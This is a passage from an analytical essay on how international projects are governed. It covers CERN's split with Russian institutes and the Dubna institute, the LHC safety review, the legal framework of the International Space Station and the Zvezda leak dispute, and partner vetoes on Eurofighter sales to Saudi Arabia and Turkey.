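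Under this rule, CERN cannot do research that its members want to keep secret or sell exclusively. The members can accept this because knowledge of how particles behave at very high energies has few direct military or commercial uses. A project whose results were valuable mainly because others lacked them would lose more by adopting the rule.

Article II binds CERN, not its members, so unlike ITER's clause on peaceful use, it does not stop a member from using a published result in a weapon. The duty to publish covers only results, but visiting scientists also learn how to build detectors and run large computing systems, and they take those skills home. This transfer of skills became a problem after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

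### The break with Russia

Russia was never a member of CERN, but it was an observer at the Council and had a cooperation agreement. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). In March 2022, the Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. That June, the Council declared in *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) that it intended to let the agreement with Russia expire.

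In December 2023, the CERN Council confirmed that cooperation would end with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023). The decision applied to institutes rather than nationalities, so Russian scientists employed elsewhere could stay.

The ballot was secret, but The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* reported that 17 members voted to end the cooperation and six abstained. With 23 members, the two-thirds rule required 16 votes, so two more abstentions would have defeated the decision. Of the two host states, France voted with the majority and Switzerland abstained.

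Supporters of the break pointed out that Russian scientific institutes had publicly backed the war and that some worked on military projects. Opponents thought CERN was giving up its historic role of keeping scientists in contact across hostile borders. One opponent, the German physicist Hannes Jung, who helped found the group Science4Peace, warned in a Swissinfo interview that other countries could face the same treatment. Both sides appealed to this tradition. The Council's 2022 resolution described collaboration across borders as "a driver for peace" and concluded that aggression against another country ran against CERN's values.

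Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successor states, supported CERN's break with Russia. He told Physics Today that CERN's Cold War record was a poor guide because this was "a hot war". This answers the argument from CERN's history but does not show that the break would influence Russia.

CERN could afford the cost. Together with its partners, it had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments, and 50 million francs' worth of equipment and other contributions to upgrades. About 90 scientists could stay because they found posts at institutes in Europe or the United States. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but had a year's access to CERN's data to finish their theses.

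There is less evidence that the break put pressure on Moscow. The Russian foreign ministry called the break "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). But Mikhail Kovalchuk, who runs Russia's Kurchatov Institute and has influence with Vladimir Putin, described the return of its specialists as a gift, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024). His remark lends some support to the critics' fear that isolation suits Russian hardliners, though he also had an obvious reason to present a loss as a gain.

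### The exception for the Joint Institute

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, north of Moscow, is an intergovernmental organisation like CERN and has its own cooperation agreement with it. In June 2024, the Council voted on whether to end that agreement too. According to Meduza, 13 of the 23 members wanted to end it, three fewer than the rule required. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that many countries abstained and that only Hungary clearly opposed ending the agreement. The official record, CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024), gives the decision but not the votes.

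Most members voted to end the agreement, but the Council required a two-thirds majority to do so. The agreement renews every five years unless one side gives notice, so it now runs until January 2030. It would have lapsed if renewal had needed a two-thirds vote. The Convention requires that majority for cooperation with outside bodies, and because the Council also applied it to ending the cooperation, a controversial partner is as hard to drop as it is to take on.

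CERN kept the restrictions it had imposed in 2022. The two organisations do not start new joint projects, and only Joint Institute scientists who already worked with CERN can continue. Supporters of the agreement, including Jung, saw it as a channel worth keeping open. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate to the Council, objected that Russia dominates the Joint Institute and that some of its research has military uses. CERN's spokesperson replied that CERN does only peaceful research and that its relations with the institute were now symbolic.

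Hryn'ova (2026) makes the fullest case against the institute in *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*. Hryn'ova, a physicist from Ukraine who works on an LHC experiment, had campaigned against the agreement before the vote. Russia paid over 80 per cent of the institute's budget in 2023, and 93 per cent of the institute's staff are Russian citizens. The institute's research plans listed Raduga, a missile design bureau in Dubna, as a participant in one of its computing projects. In 2014, the institute reported testing parts of a detector system at a CERN accelerator and at Raduga, where a military representative supervised the tests.

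These documents show that the institute worked with a missile designer. They do not show that anything from CERN ended up in a missile, and Hryn'ova's claim that the institute's cooperation made Russia's recent missile improvements possible goes further than they support. By her count, though, 244 people from the institute, including family members, still had access to CERN's sites in November 2025, which is too many to call "symbolic". Physics World asked the institute for a response for *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research ‘deeply embedded’ in Russia’s military efforts* (2026), but the institute's spokesperson said that nobody in the administration could comment.

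Article II forbids CERN to do military work but does not mention partners that do it elsewhere, so the ban did not settle whether CERN should keep working with Russia and the Joint Institute. CERN quoted the ban in its resolution on Russia and in its June 2022 resolution on the Joint Institute, which also acknowledged the institute's close ties to the Russian government. Two years later, CERN had ended its agreement with Russia but kept the one with the Joint Institute.

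### Could the collisions cause a catastrophe?

Before the LHC started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would destroy the Earth. They worried that the collisions would create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the planet, or strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same.

A group of scientists had examined these fears for CERN in 2003 and found no danger. CERN's management then asked a second group to update the analysis (Ellis, in the talk *The LHC is safe*). This group, John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Igor Tkachev and Urs Wiedemann, reached the same conclusion. Physics World described all five as being "of CERN".

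The central argument of *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) is about cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Some cosmic rays strike the atmosphere with more energy than the LHC can reach, and they have done so for billions of years. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have destroyed the Earth long ago.

This argument has a gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at almost the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams collide head-on, so a black hole made there could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. Steven Giddings and Mangano addressed this in a separate paper on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes of any type that could threaten the Earth. Cosmic rays hit these stars too, yet astronomers observe very old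 ones that have survived.

The president of the CERN Council asked for an independent opinion on both papers. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* lists the panel's members as Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Bryan Webber, Fabio Zwirner and the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. The full committee endorsed the panel's report. The panel was independent of the papers' authors, but the committee advises CERN's own Council.

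Two opponents, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC from starting. A federal judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction in September 2008, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It held that a speculative fear of harm was not grounds to sue, and that the United States, as only an observer at CERN, did not control the collider. Germany's constitutional court also rejected a complaint in 2010, because the complainant had not coherently explained how the damage would happen. Even a victory there might have achieved little, since Germany has only one vote in the CERN Council.

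The American ruling illustrates a more serious objection. If the LHC had destroyed the Earth, it would have killed billions of people whose governments had no vote at CERN and whose courts could not have stopped the project. CERN commissioned the safety review, its own committee checked it, and its member states stood to gain from the research.

The reply is that if the same collisions already happen naturally throughout the universe, as the cosmic-ray argument holds, the LHC exposes nobody to a new risk, and other states have nothing to consent to. CERN also published the reasoning, so physicists anywhere could check it for mistakes.

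This is a good reply if the physics is right, and the case for it is strong. The reviewers could still have overlooked something, and people who want a machine to run are not ideal judges of that. Scientific academies in non-member states could easily have named a second panel. That would have answered the complaint about who judged the risk, though people outside CERN's member states would still have had no say in whether to take it.

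## The International Space Station and each partner's control of its own modules

Each partner in the International Space Station keeps legal control of the modules it provides, while the American space agency, NASA, coordinates the station as a whole. The station has no single safety regulator like ITER's or single rulebook like CERN's. Continuously occupied for more than 25 years, it has a Russian segment and an American one, which includes modules from Europe and Japan and a Canadian robotic arm. The two segments depend on each other, as *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter* explained.

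Separate control let the partners start building without first agreeing on a common law. But the modules share air, so a crack in one partner's module can endanger another partner's astronauts.

### Three layers of agreement

The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) includes the full text of the station's 1998 founding agreement. The agreement's eleven European signatories act together as one partner, making five partners in all. Two further layers of agreement set out the details.

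| Layer | Who agrees it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Founding agreement | The governments | Jurisdiction, ownership, peaceful use, liability, crime, protection of data, withdrawal |
| Four memoranda of understanding | NASA and each of the other partners | Management boards, shares in the laboratories, crew selection, what happens when consensus fails |
| Implementing arrangements | NASA and one or more of the other agencies | Working details under the memoranda |

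Each text must be consistent with those above it. Amending the founding agreement requires the written consent of every government it binds and, unless the change affects only the list of modules, a new round of ratification. The partners therefore had good reason to leave anything that might change to the agencies.

The agreement does not provide for a memorandum between, for example, the European and Russian agencies, so NASA is at the centre of the detailed bargaining. NASA cannot trade away the rights of an agency that is not party to a memorandum, because changing a clause that gives such an agency rights or duties requires its written consent.

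### Whose law applies in which module

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it. *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station* (Zhukov, 1999) describes how the negotiators therefore had to decide whether to treat the station as a single object. If they had, one state, probably the United States, could have registered it and applied its own law throughout. Under Article 5 of the 1998 agreement, each partner instead registers its own modules and keeps "jurisdiction and control" over them.

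Each partner also keeps jurisdiction over its own nationals anywhere on the station. These two rules overlap when, for example, a Japanese astronaut works in the European laboratory. The agreement leaves such overlaps to the memoranda and joint procedures. Its patent rule is clearer. An invention counts as made in the state that registered the module, whatever the inventor's nationality. For a European module, any of the European partner states may treat the invention as made on its own territory.

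An astronaut's own country has the first right to prosecute crimes on the station. If an American astronaut deliberately damaged the Japanese laboratory, the United States could prosecute, and Japan could ask for consultations. Japan could then prosecute only if, within 90 days or another agreed period, the United States either consented or failed to give an assurance that it would submit the case to its own prosecutors. Japan could not take over the case just because it expected an American court to be lenient.

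Japan would also need custody of the accused. If two states have no extradition treaty, the state receiving the request may choose to treat the station agreement as one, provided its own law allows it. This would be little help with a Russian suspect in Russia, whose constitution forbids extraditing its citizens.

### Who judges whether a use is peaceful

The agreement dedicates the station to "peaceful purposes" but does not define the phrase, which governments have long interpreted differently. The United States takes "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive, which permits military research. Japan's parliament resolved in 1969 that the country would use space only for peaceful purposes, and for decades Japanese governments took this to exclude military use. A shared definition would have required one of the two countries to give up its interpretation.

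Article 9 avoids the problem by letting the partner that provides a module decide whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. The United States can therefore approve a military sensor for an American module under its own definition, and Japan can refuse to allow the same sensor on a Japanese one. This matters because a partner that supplies resources such as electricity receives a fixed share of the space in another partner's laboratory in return.

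In 2009, the United States mounted an instrument for imaging coastal waters on the outside of Kibo, the Japanese laboratory. The US Office of Naval Research had sponsored it, so Japan had to consider whether a navy's instrument was peaceful, and evidently accepted it. The case was easy because images of coastal waters have many civilian uses and Japan had passed a law in 2008 that allowed some defensive uses of space.

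The provider's power is deliberately limited, since no partner may invoke the clause to stop another from using resources from the station's infrastructure. If Europe objected to a military experiment in an American laboratory, it could keep the experiment out of its own module but could not use the clause to deny the Americans their share of electricity. This is enough for a government that only wants to keep military work out of its own laboratory, but one that thinks the work itself is wrong would still be helping to run the station where it takes place.

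The other partners also have no right under the clause to inspect an experiment or overrule the provider. They can ask for consultations, but can go to arbitration only if the states concerned agree. Regardless of the provider's opinion, the Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and the station must remain civil even if the partners add to it.

### Experiments on astronauts

The partners had to regulate medical research jointly, rather than leave it to the owner of each module, because only a few people are on the station at a time and a study that one country designs usually needs volunteers from others. Article 11 of the agreement requires each partner to approve a common code of conduct before it sends anyone. The *Code of Conduct for the International Space Station Crew* (2000) forbids research on an astronaut unless the astronaut consents in writing and the Human Research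 Multilateral Review Board, a joint body of the partner agencies, approves it in writing.

National review takes place before the joint board's review. Suppose European physiologists want to study the immune system by taking six blood samples each from a European, an American and a Japanese astronaut. An ethics committee in Europe reviews the plan, and NASA's institutional review board and its Japanese counterpart review it for their own astronauts. If the Japanese reviewers accept only four samples, the physiologists can take four from everyone or look for another volunteer.

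The revised plan then goes to the joint board, which is better placed than a national committee to notice that several countries' experiments would together take too much blood from the same person. If the board approves, the researchers brief the astronauts, who each sign or decline. An astronaut who has signed can still withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

The strictest reviewer therefore tends to set the limit, as when partners build to the stricter of two safety standards. This makes studies slower and sometimes smaller, which is a loss when there are so few subjects. The code also forbids punishing anyone who withdraws, but an astronaut who hopes for another flight may still find it hard to refuse the agencies that choose the crews.

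### Safety decisions when consensus fails

Under Article 7, NASA sets the overall safety requirements and plans, and Canada, Europe, Japan and Russia each write and carry out the detailed requirements for their own modules and equipment. A partner may decide a design question alone if it concerns only that partner's module and the agreed programme documents do not cover it. A partner planning a significant design change that may affect the others must tell them as early as possible.

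The management boards aim for consensus but do not always need it. NASA chairs the Multilateral Coordination Board, the senior joint body for running the station. Under the memoranda, the chair may decide if the members cannot agree in the time available, so a single objection is not a veto.

Partners that still disagree can ask for talks between governments, and the United States must convene all the partners if one of them requests it. They can then use conciliation, mediation or arbitration, but only if the states concerned agree on the method. This process is too slow for an emergency in orbit, and it is weaker than CERN's arrangement with its host states, which accepted arbitration in advance.

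### The leak in the Russian segment

A leak in Zvezda, a Russian module in orbit since 2000, has long tested this division of responsibility. Engineers first noticed the leak in 2019, in a small transfer tunnel at the module's far end that leads to a docking port for cargo ships. The tunnel is known by its Russian abbreviation, PrK.

In March 2021, cosmonauts set out to drill and seal two cracks. One was 22 millimetres long and about a tenth of a millimetre wide, according to *Cosmonauts seal air leak in Russian module of the International Space Station*. NASA and the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, both said at the time that the crew was in no danger.

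The leak grew again in February 2024. Smithsonian magazine's *A Leak on the International Space Station Is Growing* reported that Joel Montalbano, NASA's station programme manager, still saw no effect on crew safety. Later that year, Bob Cabana, chair of the station's advisory committee, disclosed that the two agencies disagreed. NASA worried about the tunnel's structure and "the possibility of a catastrophic failure", whereas the Russian team did not think it realistic that the tunnel would disintegrate. Christopher Newman's analysis in allAfrica, *Cracks in the International Space Station Are Causing Air Leaks* (2026), quotes both positions.

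They also disagreed about the cause. According to Cabana, Russian engineers blamed metal fatigue from small vibrations. NASA suspected a combination of pressure, mechanical stress, stress left in the metal, the metal's properties and its exposure to the environment. Reducing vibration might prevent new cracks if it were the main cause, but if the metal had weakened for several reasons, cracks could keep appearing elsewhere in the tunnel.

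Published leak rates vary with the date and the source. Space Daily's *A Russian module called Zvezda has been venting the space station's air* (2026) gives a rate of 1.7 kilograms a day at one point. It also reports that NASA's auditors rate the leak as the station's highest open safety risk. In June 2026, NASA put the rate at two pounds (0.9 kilograms) a day, while Billings (2026), in *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks*, put it at about one pound.

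These rates are a poor measure of the danger. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell told Billings that supplies on board could easily replace the lost air. McDowell was more worried that a small crack could suddenly become much larger, which was "unlikely but not impossible" and could lead to the loss of the station and its crew. Two agencies can therefore agree on the leak rate and still disagree about whether the tunnel is safe.

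#### The repair of 5 June 2026

The leak had recently seemed to be under control until Roscosmos noticed the higher rate in the first week of June 2026 and found new places in the tunnel that might be leaking. NASA said in a statement that Roscosmos then decided to start a more extensive repair on Friday 5 June, which involved cutting a bracket to reach one of these places. NASA thought the method could increase the risk to the structure. Roscosmos maintained there was "no threat to crew safety or onboard systems", according to Axios' *Why the International Space Station keeps leaking* (2026).

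As its own precaution, NASA ordered astronauts at 13:04 UTC to take shelter and prepare for evacuation (EarthSky, 2026). The order covered five people, who were to wait in a docked SpaceX Dragon capsule. One was the American Chris Williams, who had travelled to the station on a Russian Soyuz. The other four had arrived on the Dragon, including the Russian Andrey Fedyaev. EarthSky lists a Russian among those who sheltered, but Billings could not establish whether Fedyaev had gone in. Two other cosmonauts stayed outside the capsule to deal with the leak.

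Less than two hours after the order, NASA called the crew back. Roscosmos had put off cutting the bracket and decided to take measurements instead. It later applied more sealant. NASA "strongly supported" the pause but did not say that it had ordered or negotiated it. The shelter order may have put pressure on Roscosmos, but Billings raises the possibility that the order came from a misunderstanding between the two control centres.

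NASA could protect its astronauts without Russian consent, and Roscosmos could prepare a repair that NASA considered risky. Under an earlier compromise, in place by late 2024, crews closed the hatch between the two segments while cosmonauts had the tunnel open. Like the shelter order, this limited the harm from a sudden failure but left unresolved how likely one was.

It is unclear whether NASA could lawfully have forbidden the repair. Russia had jurisdiction over the module and the cosmonauts, wrote the module's detailed safety plans and had a duty to keep it working. NASA could reply that it sets the overall safety requirements, and that one partner should not decide alone about a tunnel whose failure might destroy the station. NASA's position seems the better reading of Article 7. But NASA had no practical way to enforce a ban, since the cosmonauts making the repair worked for Roscosmos.

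#### Who would pay

If the repair had burst the tunnel and wrecked an American laboratory, the United States would probably have had no claim against Russia. Under Article 16, the partner states give up claims against one another, and against one another's contractors, for damage from station activities, and they must make their own contractors do the same. The waiver does not cover wilful misconduct or claims by injured people or the families of the dead.

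This waiver lets states join without the risk of having to pay for damage to another partner's module, but it also removes one financial reason to be careful with other partners' property. That probably mattered little in the case of the leak, because a failure would also have endangered Russia's own crew and modules.

The waiver does not cover outsiders. If debris from the station injures people on the ground, their governments can claim under the Liability Convention of 1972, and the partners would have to discuss how to share the cost. In 2024, Scientific American reported that NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had worried for years that the station might fail before NASA could bring it down under control. Repairing the tunnel therefore also matters to the safety of people in countries that have no say in the repair.

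#### Closing the tunnel

After the June alert, Roscosmos told NASA that it would seal off the tunnel from the rest of the station. The heads of the two agencies, Jared Isaacman and Dmitry Bakanov, discussed a solution in July and agreed to keep operating the station through 2030, as *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026) reported. In 2024, Russia had committed only until 2028.

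By late November 2026, the partners had decided to keep the tunnel permanently closed, according to Zak's *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda*. A Russian cargo ship now has to dock twice. The crew unloads it through another module, and it then moves to the port behind the tunnel, where the hatches stay shut and its engines are best placed to correct the station's orbit. Progress MS-36, the first ship to follow this plan, docked at the Rassvet module on 26 November, Wicho (2026) reported in *La cápsula de carga Progress MS-36 se convierte en la primera*.

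Closing the tunnel stops a leak there from draining air from the rest of the station. The agencies can accept this solution without agreeing on what caused the cracks or how dangerous they were. The structural risk remains, because the tunnel still connects the cargo ship to the station and bears the force when the ship fires its engines. If NASA was right that mechanical stress contributed to the cracks, the agencies still need to monitor the tunnel.

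The two agencies also share less information about other matters. NASA declined to give the launch time of Progress MS-36 and referred journalists to Roscosmos, which had become more secretive after drone attacks on another Russian launch site, according to Geekweek Interia's *Rosyjski robot humanoidalny leci na ISS. NASA nie podała nawet godziny startu* (2026).

### Technical data and American export rules

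An agency can judge the safety of another partner's module only if it has enough technical data. Under Article 19, the agencies must give each other the data and goods that both sides consider necessary for their work. There are normally no restrictions on the data they exchange about safety and how the modules fit together. An agency that has to hand over more sensitive material, such as detailed designs or manufacturing methods, may mark it as protected.

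An export-control mark can limit the recipient to using the data for the station, and can bar anyone except the receiving agency and its contractors from using it without the supplier state's written permission. This is a form of re-export consent, which is also the central issue in disputes over selling jointly built weapons. Trade secrets get similar protection. Partners exchange classified data only if both sides agree, and the recipient must guard it at least as well as the supplier does. These duties continue after a state leaves the project.

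The supplier can refuse to share data by denying that it is necessary, since both sides must agree that it is, or by citing its own law, since Article 19 does not require any state to break its export rules. Most of the article's protections do not cover exchanges between companies, which depend on national law.

The gap for companies caused trouble in the United States, where contractors do much of NASA's work. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military technology, explaining a controlled design to a foreign engineer counts as an export even if it happens inside the United States. Contractors generally needed a technical assistance agreement, which the State Department had to approve and the foreign partner had to sign. The foreign agencies objected because they thought these agreements duplicated the ones they already had with NASA.

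The International Space Station Independent Safety Task Force, which Congress had told NASA to set up to look for threats to the station, treated a law meant to protect American security as a safety problem in its *Final Report* (2007). Contractors made up most of the operations workforce and had to be able to talk directly to their foreign counterparts when something went wrong, so the task force urged the State Department to exempt them from the law for work on integrating and safely operating the station. It warned of a danger but did not attribute any accident to the law.

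American law also restricted payments for the station to put pressure on Russia. The Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000 barred NASA from making certain station payments to the Russian space agency unless the president certified that Russia was acting against the spread of weapons technology to Iran. By 2005, the station depended on Russia and NASA needed to buy seats on Russian Soyuz spacecraft, so Congress amended the law to allow the purchases.

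### China's exclusion

China is not a partner, and under the founding agreement any existing partner can keep it out. Adding a partner would require an amendment that all the governments accept, and even a single Chinese experiment requires advance notice and consensus among the partners. The United States could therefore exclude China without a special domestic law.

Since 2011, Congress has included a stricter rule, the Wolf Amendment, in NASA's budget. It bars NASA from working bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress authorises the work. Later versions also allow such work if NASA, after consulting the FBI, certifies that there is no risk of passing on sensitive technology. The rule does not bind the other partners, and two European astronauts trained with Chinese crews in 2017. That year, a Chinese university also sent an experiment to the station through an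 American company, avoiding direct cooperation with NASA.

Excluding China kept it away from the partners' hardware but not out of human spaceflight. China built its own station, Tiangong, where crews have lived continuously since 2022. It might have done so even as a partner, so Tiangong's success does not prove that exclusion was a mistake. But Tiangong has changed US concerns. A bill that was awaiting approval in June 2026 would keep the International Space Station in service until 2032, and according to allAfrica, it includes a warning against leaving China as the only country with a continued human presence in low Earth orbit.

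## Eurofighter and national vetoes on exports

Every Eurofighter Typhoon contains major parts from Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain, so when Britain sells one, the other three governments each have to decide whether to accept the customer. The four states cannot separate their contributions the way space station partners can when they keep experiments they dislike out of their own modules.

### One aircraft from four countries

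Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain manage the programme through a joint agency called NETMA, the NATO Eurofighter and Tornado Management Agency. Its counterpart in industry is Eurofighter Jagdflugzeug GmbH, a company registered in Munich that coordinates the design, production and upgrading of the aircraft, according to Eurofighter's *Media Guide* (2022). BAE Systems in Britain, Leonardo in Italy, and Airbus in Germany and Spain do most of the work.

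The partners divided the work roughly according to how many aircraft each had promised to order. In development, Britain and Germany had 33 per cent each, Italy 21 per cent and Spain 13 per cent. The consultancy PwC Strategy& gives slightly different shares for component production, and separate ones for the engine. Eurofighter's *The Programme* lists the four sites where the companies assemble the aircraft.

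| Partner | Airframe components | Engine | Final assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 37%: front fuselage, part of the rear fuselage | 34%: combustion chamber, high-pressure turbine | Warton |
| Germany | 29%: centre fuselage | 30%: compressors, control unit | Manching |
| Italy | 20%: left wing, part of the rear fuselage | 20%: low-pressure turbine, afterburner | Turin |
| Spain | 14%: right wing | 16%: exhaust nozzle | Getafe |

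Each of the four partner countries has its own assembly line, which provides jobs and lets it finish its own aircraft, but each still depends on the others for parts. The British line at Warton needs a centre fuselage from Germany and one wing each from Italy and Spain. If a partner objects to the customer, Britain cannot simply order that partner's parts elsewhere.

### Four authorities that clear it to fly

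Each of the four partner states has its own military airworthiness authority. Until 2016, all four authorities had to agree on any change to the Typhoon's design or operating limits (ADS Advance, *Eurofighter and NETMA streamline Type and Airworthiness Certification process*, 2016). The process was slow because the companies constantly had to correct faults and replace components that had gone out of production. In late 2013, ministers from the four countries agreed that it no longer suited the programme.

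NETMA proposed that all four countries fully adopt EMAR 21, a common European set of design rules. The task force working on the problem rejected this, according to its chair, a British regulator (Robinson, 2016, *Benefits of Mutual Recognition in support of the Typhoon programme*). The countries agreed instead to bring EMAR 21 into their national rules in phases. Meanwhile, each authority would examine the other three and decide whether to trust their work.

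Each authority filled in a questionnaire about its powers and methods, such as whether it could register aircraft, and then studied the others' answers. Between July and October 2015, small teams spent three days at each authority. The UK government's *Italian, German, Spanish and UK MAAs conduct Recognition* (2016) describes the British team's visits abroad as almost entirely PowerPoint presentations. The visits were a fairly weak test, because presentations can show how an authority is supposed to work but not whether its inspectors catch mistakes. All four authorities signed certificates of recognition in Munich on 28 January 2016.

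The authorities recognised one another despite considerable differences. The German authority concentrates on certifying each type of aircraft, a practice that dates back to dozens of fatal accidents with the F-104 Starfighter in the 1960s and 1970s. The Spanish authority relies on a separate public institute for technical expertise. In Britain, project office staff can certify minor modifications for the regulator, so the visitors asked how the regulator kept this role from conflicting with the staff's duty to deliver the project.

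Recognition lets one authority use another's evidence without repeating the work. Italy and Spain, for example, accepted Britain's test and certification evidence for an upgrade called P1Eb. The authorities also let the companies classify design changes as major or minor and approve the minor ones themselves. Robinson expected the companies to use these privileges about 70 times a year. But each authority must still be confident that its own country's aircraft are safe, so it can ask for more evidence or refuse a clearance.

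Shared evidence is also less useful where the national fleets carry different equipment. Britain arms its Typhoons with the short-range ASRAAM missile, while the other three partners use the IRIS-T. Evidence that one separates safely from the wing does not show that the other does.

The French and Swiss regulators compare CERN's rules with their own, while the Typhoon authorities mainly assess one another's competence. Both methods depend on the regulators wanting roughly the same result, which for the Typhoon is a safe aircraft. The four governments don't share an aim like this when they decide who may buy it.

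### Two ways to stop a sale

A Typhoon sale needs national export licences as well as the consent of all four partner governments, which run the programme under memoranda of understanding. Any partner can therefore block a sale by withholding consent before the aircraft are built.

National licences give each state another way to control exports. If Airbus makes a centre fuselage in Germany for a Typhoon that BAE will assemble for Saudi Arabia, the German licensing authority has to approve the fuselage's export. If it refuses, BAE cannot complete the aircraft, even if Germany's partners have all granted their licences.

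Export licences are also required for weapons for aircraft that a customer already owns. Germany halted defence exports to Saudi Arabia in October 2018. The following February, the French newspaper La Tribune reported that this had blocked the delivery of Meteor air-to-air missiles, as Forrester recounted in *Cracks emerge in Franco-German export control plans*. Saudi Arabia had reportedly signed a $1.1 billion contract for the missiles to arm its Typhoons. The European company MBDA makes the Meteor, and Germany could hold up the whole contract because MBDA's German subsidiary, Bayern-Chemie, supplies the propulsion system.

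Britain controls its own parts in the same way. Its *Open General Export Licence Military Goods Collaborative Project Typhoon* does not cover exports to local companies that a foreign customer has hired to assemble or maintain aircraft. A customer that wants its own assembly line therefore needs further permission from Britain as well as from the other partner countries.

Two governments can both comply with European Union rules on arms exports and still reach opposite decisions about the same buyer. The rules require members to refuse an export that is likely to "provoke or prolong" a conflict or help a state to assert a territorial claim by force. Members may also be stricter, as a UK Parliament committee noted when France, Germany and Italy restricted arms exports to Turkey over its military action in Syria. Britain has applied its own criteria since leaving the Union.

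### Saudi Arabia, 2018 to 2024

Saudi Arabia ordered 72 Typhoons in 2007, before the dispute began, and received the last of them in 2017. Britain led that sale, which was worth about 20 billion pounds according to Jennings's *Germany drops opposition to Saudi Eurofighter sale*. The 48 more that Germany later blocked were meant to replace older jets.

Germany originally objected because of the war in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition was bombing the Houthi movement, and the murder of Jamal Khashoggi. The German foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, gave a strategic reason when she announced the change of course in January 2024. She said the Middle East had become "a completely different place" since Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and that Saudi Arabia was shooting down missiles that the Houthis fired at Israel. She called the Saudi air force's use of Eurofighters to do this "an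 open secret".

Baerbock argued that the benefit of using Saudi Typhoons defensively had grown, but this did not answer the original objections. The jets can also carry the Paveway IV guided bomb, as Forrester noted in *Saudi Arabia's F-35 option* (2026), so the same aircraft can defend a city or attack one. Later events gave her argument some support. In October 2026, Britain sent its own Typhoons to protect Saudi cities and infrastructure from Houthi attacks, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK Typhoons deployed to patrol the skies above Saudi cities*.

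Germany's approval did not quickly produce a Saudi order. When Turkey bought Typhoons in October 2025, the British government said these were the first new orders for British Typhoons since 2017. RAND had noted in early 2024 that Saudi Arabia might split its purchase between Britain and France. On 17 September 2026, the US State Department approved the sale of 48 F-35 fighters to Saudi Arabia for $24.3 billion.

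Germany's objection to the Typhoon may not have caused the loss of this business, even though the F-35 sale is for the same number of aircraft. The F-35 is a stealth aircraft, which the Typhoon is not, and President Donald Trump disclosed the sale only in November 2025. Saudi Arabia might have wanted the F-35 even if Germany had never objected, and it could still buy both.

### Turkey, April to July 2025

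The United States blocked Turkey from buying the F-35 in 2019 because Turkey had acquired a Russian air defence system. Turkey sought 40 Typhoons instead. Bloomberg reported that Germany at first withheld its consent because of tensions between Turkey and Greece, both NATO members. This objection fits the European rule against arming a state that may press a territorial claim by force.

On 17 April 2025, Germany's caretaker government of Social Democrats and Greens blocked the export of about three dozen Eurofighters to Turkey, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in Defence Industry Europe's *Germany blocks Eurofighter jet sale to Turkey amid political concerns* (2025). The reason this time was that Turkish authorities had recently arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, a leading rival of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. German officials called the arrest an "assault on Turkish democracy" and thought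 it inappropriate to go ahead with an arms deal.

Germany approved the export of 40 jets three months later, on 23 July. It sent Turkey written confirmation, according to *UK, Germany clear path for Turkey to acquire Eurofighter jets* (2025), an AFP report published by Turkish Minute. İmamoğlu was still in detention. The most obvious change was in Berlin, where Friedrich Merz's government had replaced the caretaker coalition. National vetoes are awkward for buyers because the decision can change with an election even if nothing has changed in the buyer's own country.

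The UK government's *20,000 UK jobs secured as Türkiye buys 20 Typhoon jets* presented the sale as a benefit to industry and argued that it strengthened NATO's collective deterrence. Turkey also needed newer aircraft, since some of its roughly 230 F-16 fighters are nearly 40 years old. Neither point removes the concern about Greece, because the jets also strengthen Turkey against its neighbour.

In October 2025, Turkey ordered 20 new Typhoons, half the number Germany had approved. The British government valued the deal at up to 8 billion pounds, while ADS Advance's *Twenty Typhoons bought by Türkiye* (2025) put the agreement for the aircraft and their weapons at about 5.4 billion. By November 2026, BAE had begun assembling the first aircraft's front fuselage, according to Singsit (2026), *BAE starts front-fuselage assembly for Türkiye's first Typhoon*.

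Turkey expects the first new aircraft in 2030. To fill the gap, it plans to buy 12 used Typhoons from Qatar and 12 from Oman. It was still waiting for a draft contract from Qatar in October 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey says Qatar Eurofighter jet deal still on track despite Iran war* (2026). Supplier states normally require buyers to get their consent before re-exporting combat aircraft, so the Eurofighter partners probably have a say in these sales too.

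### What the vetoes cost and what they achieved

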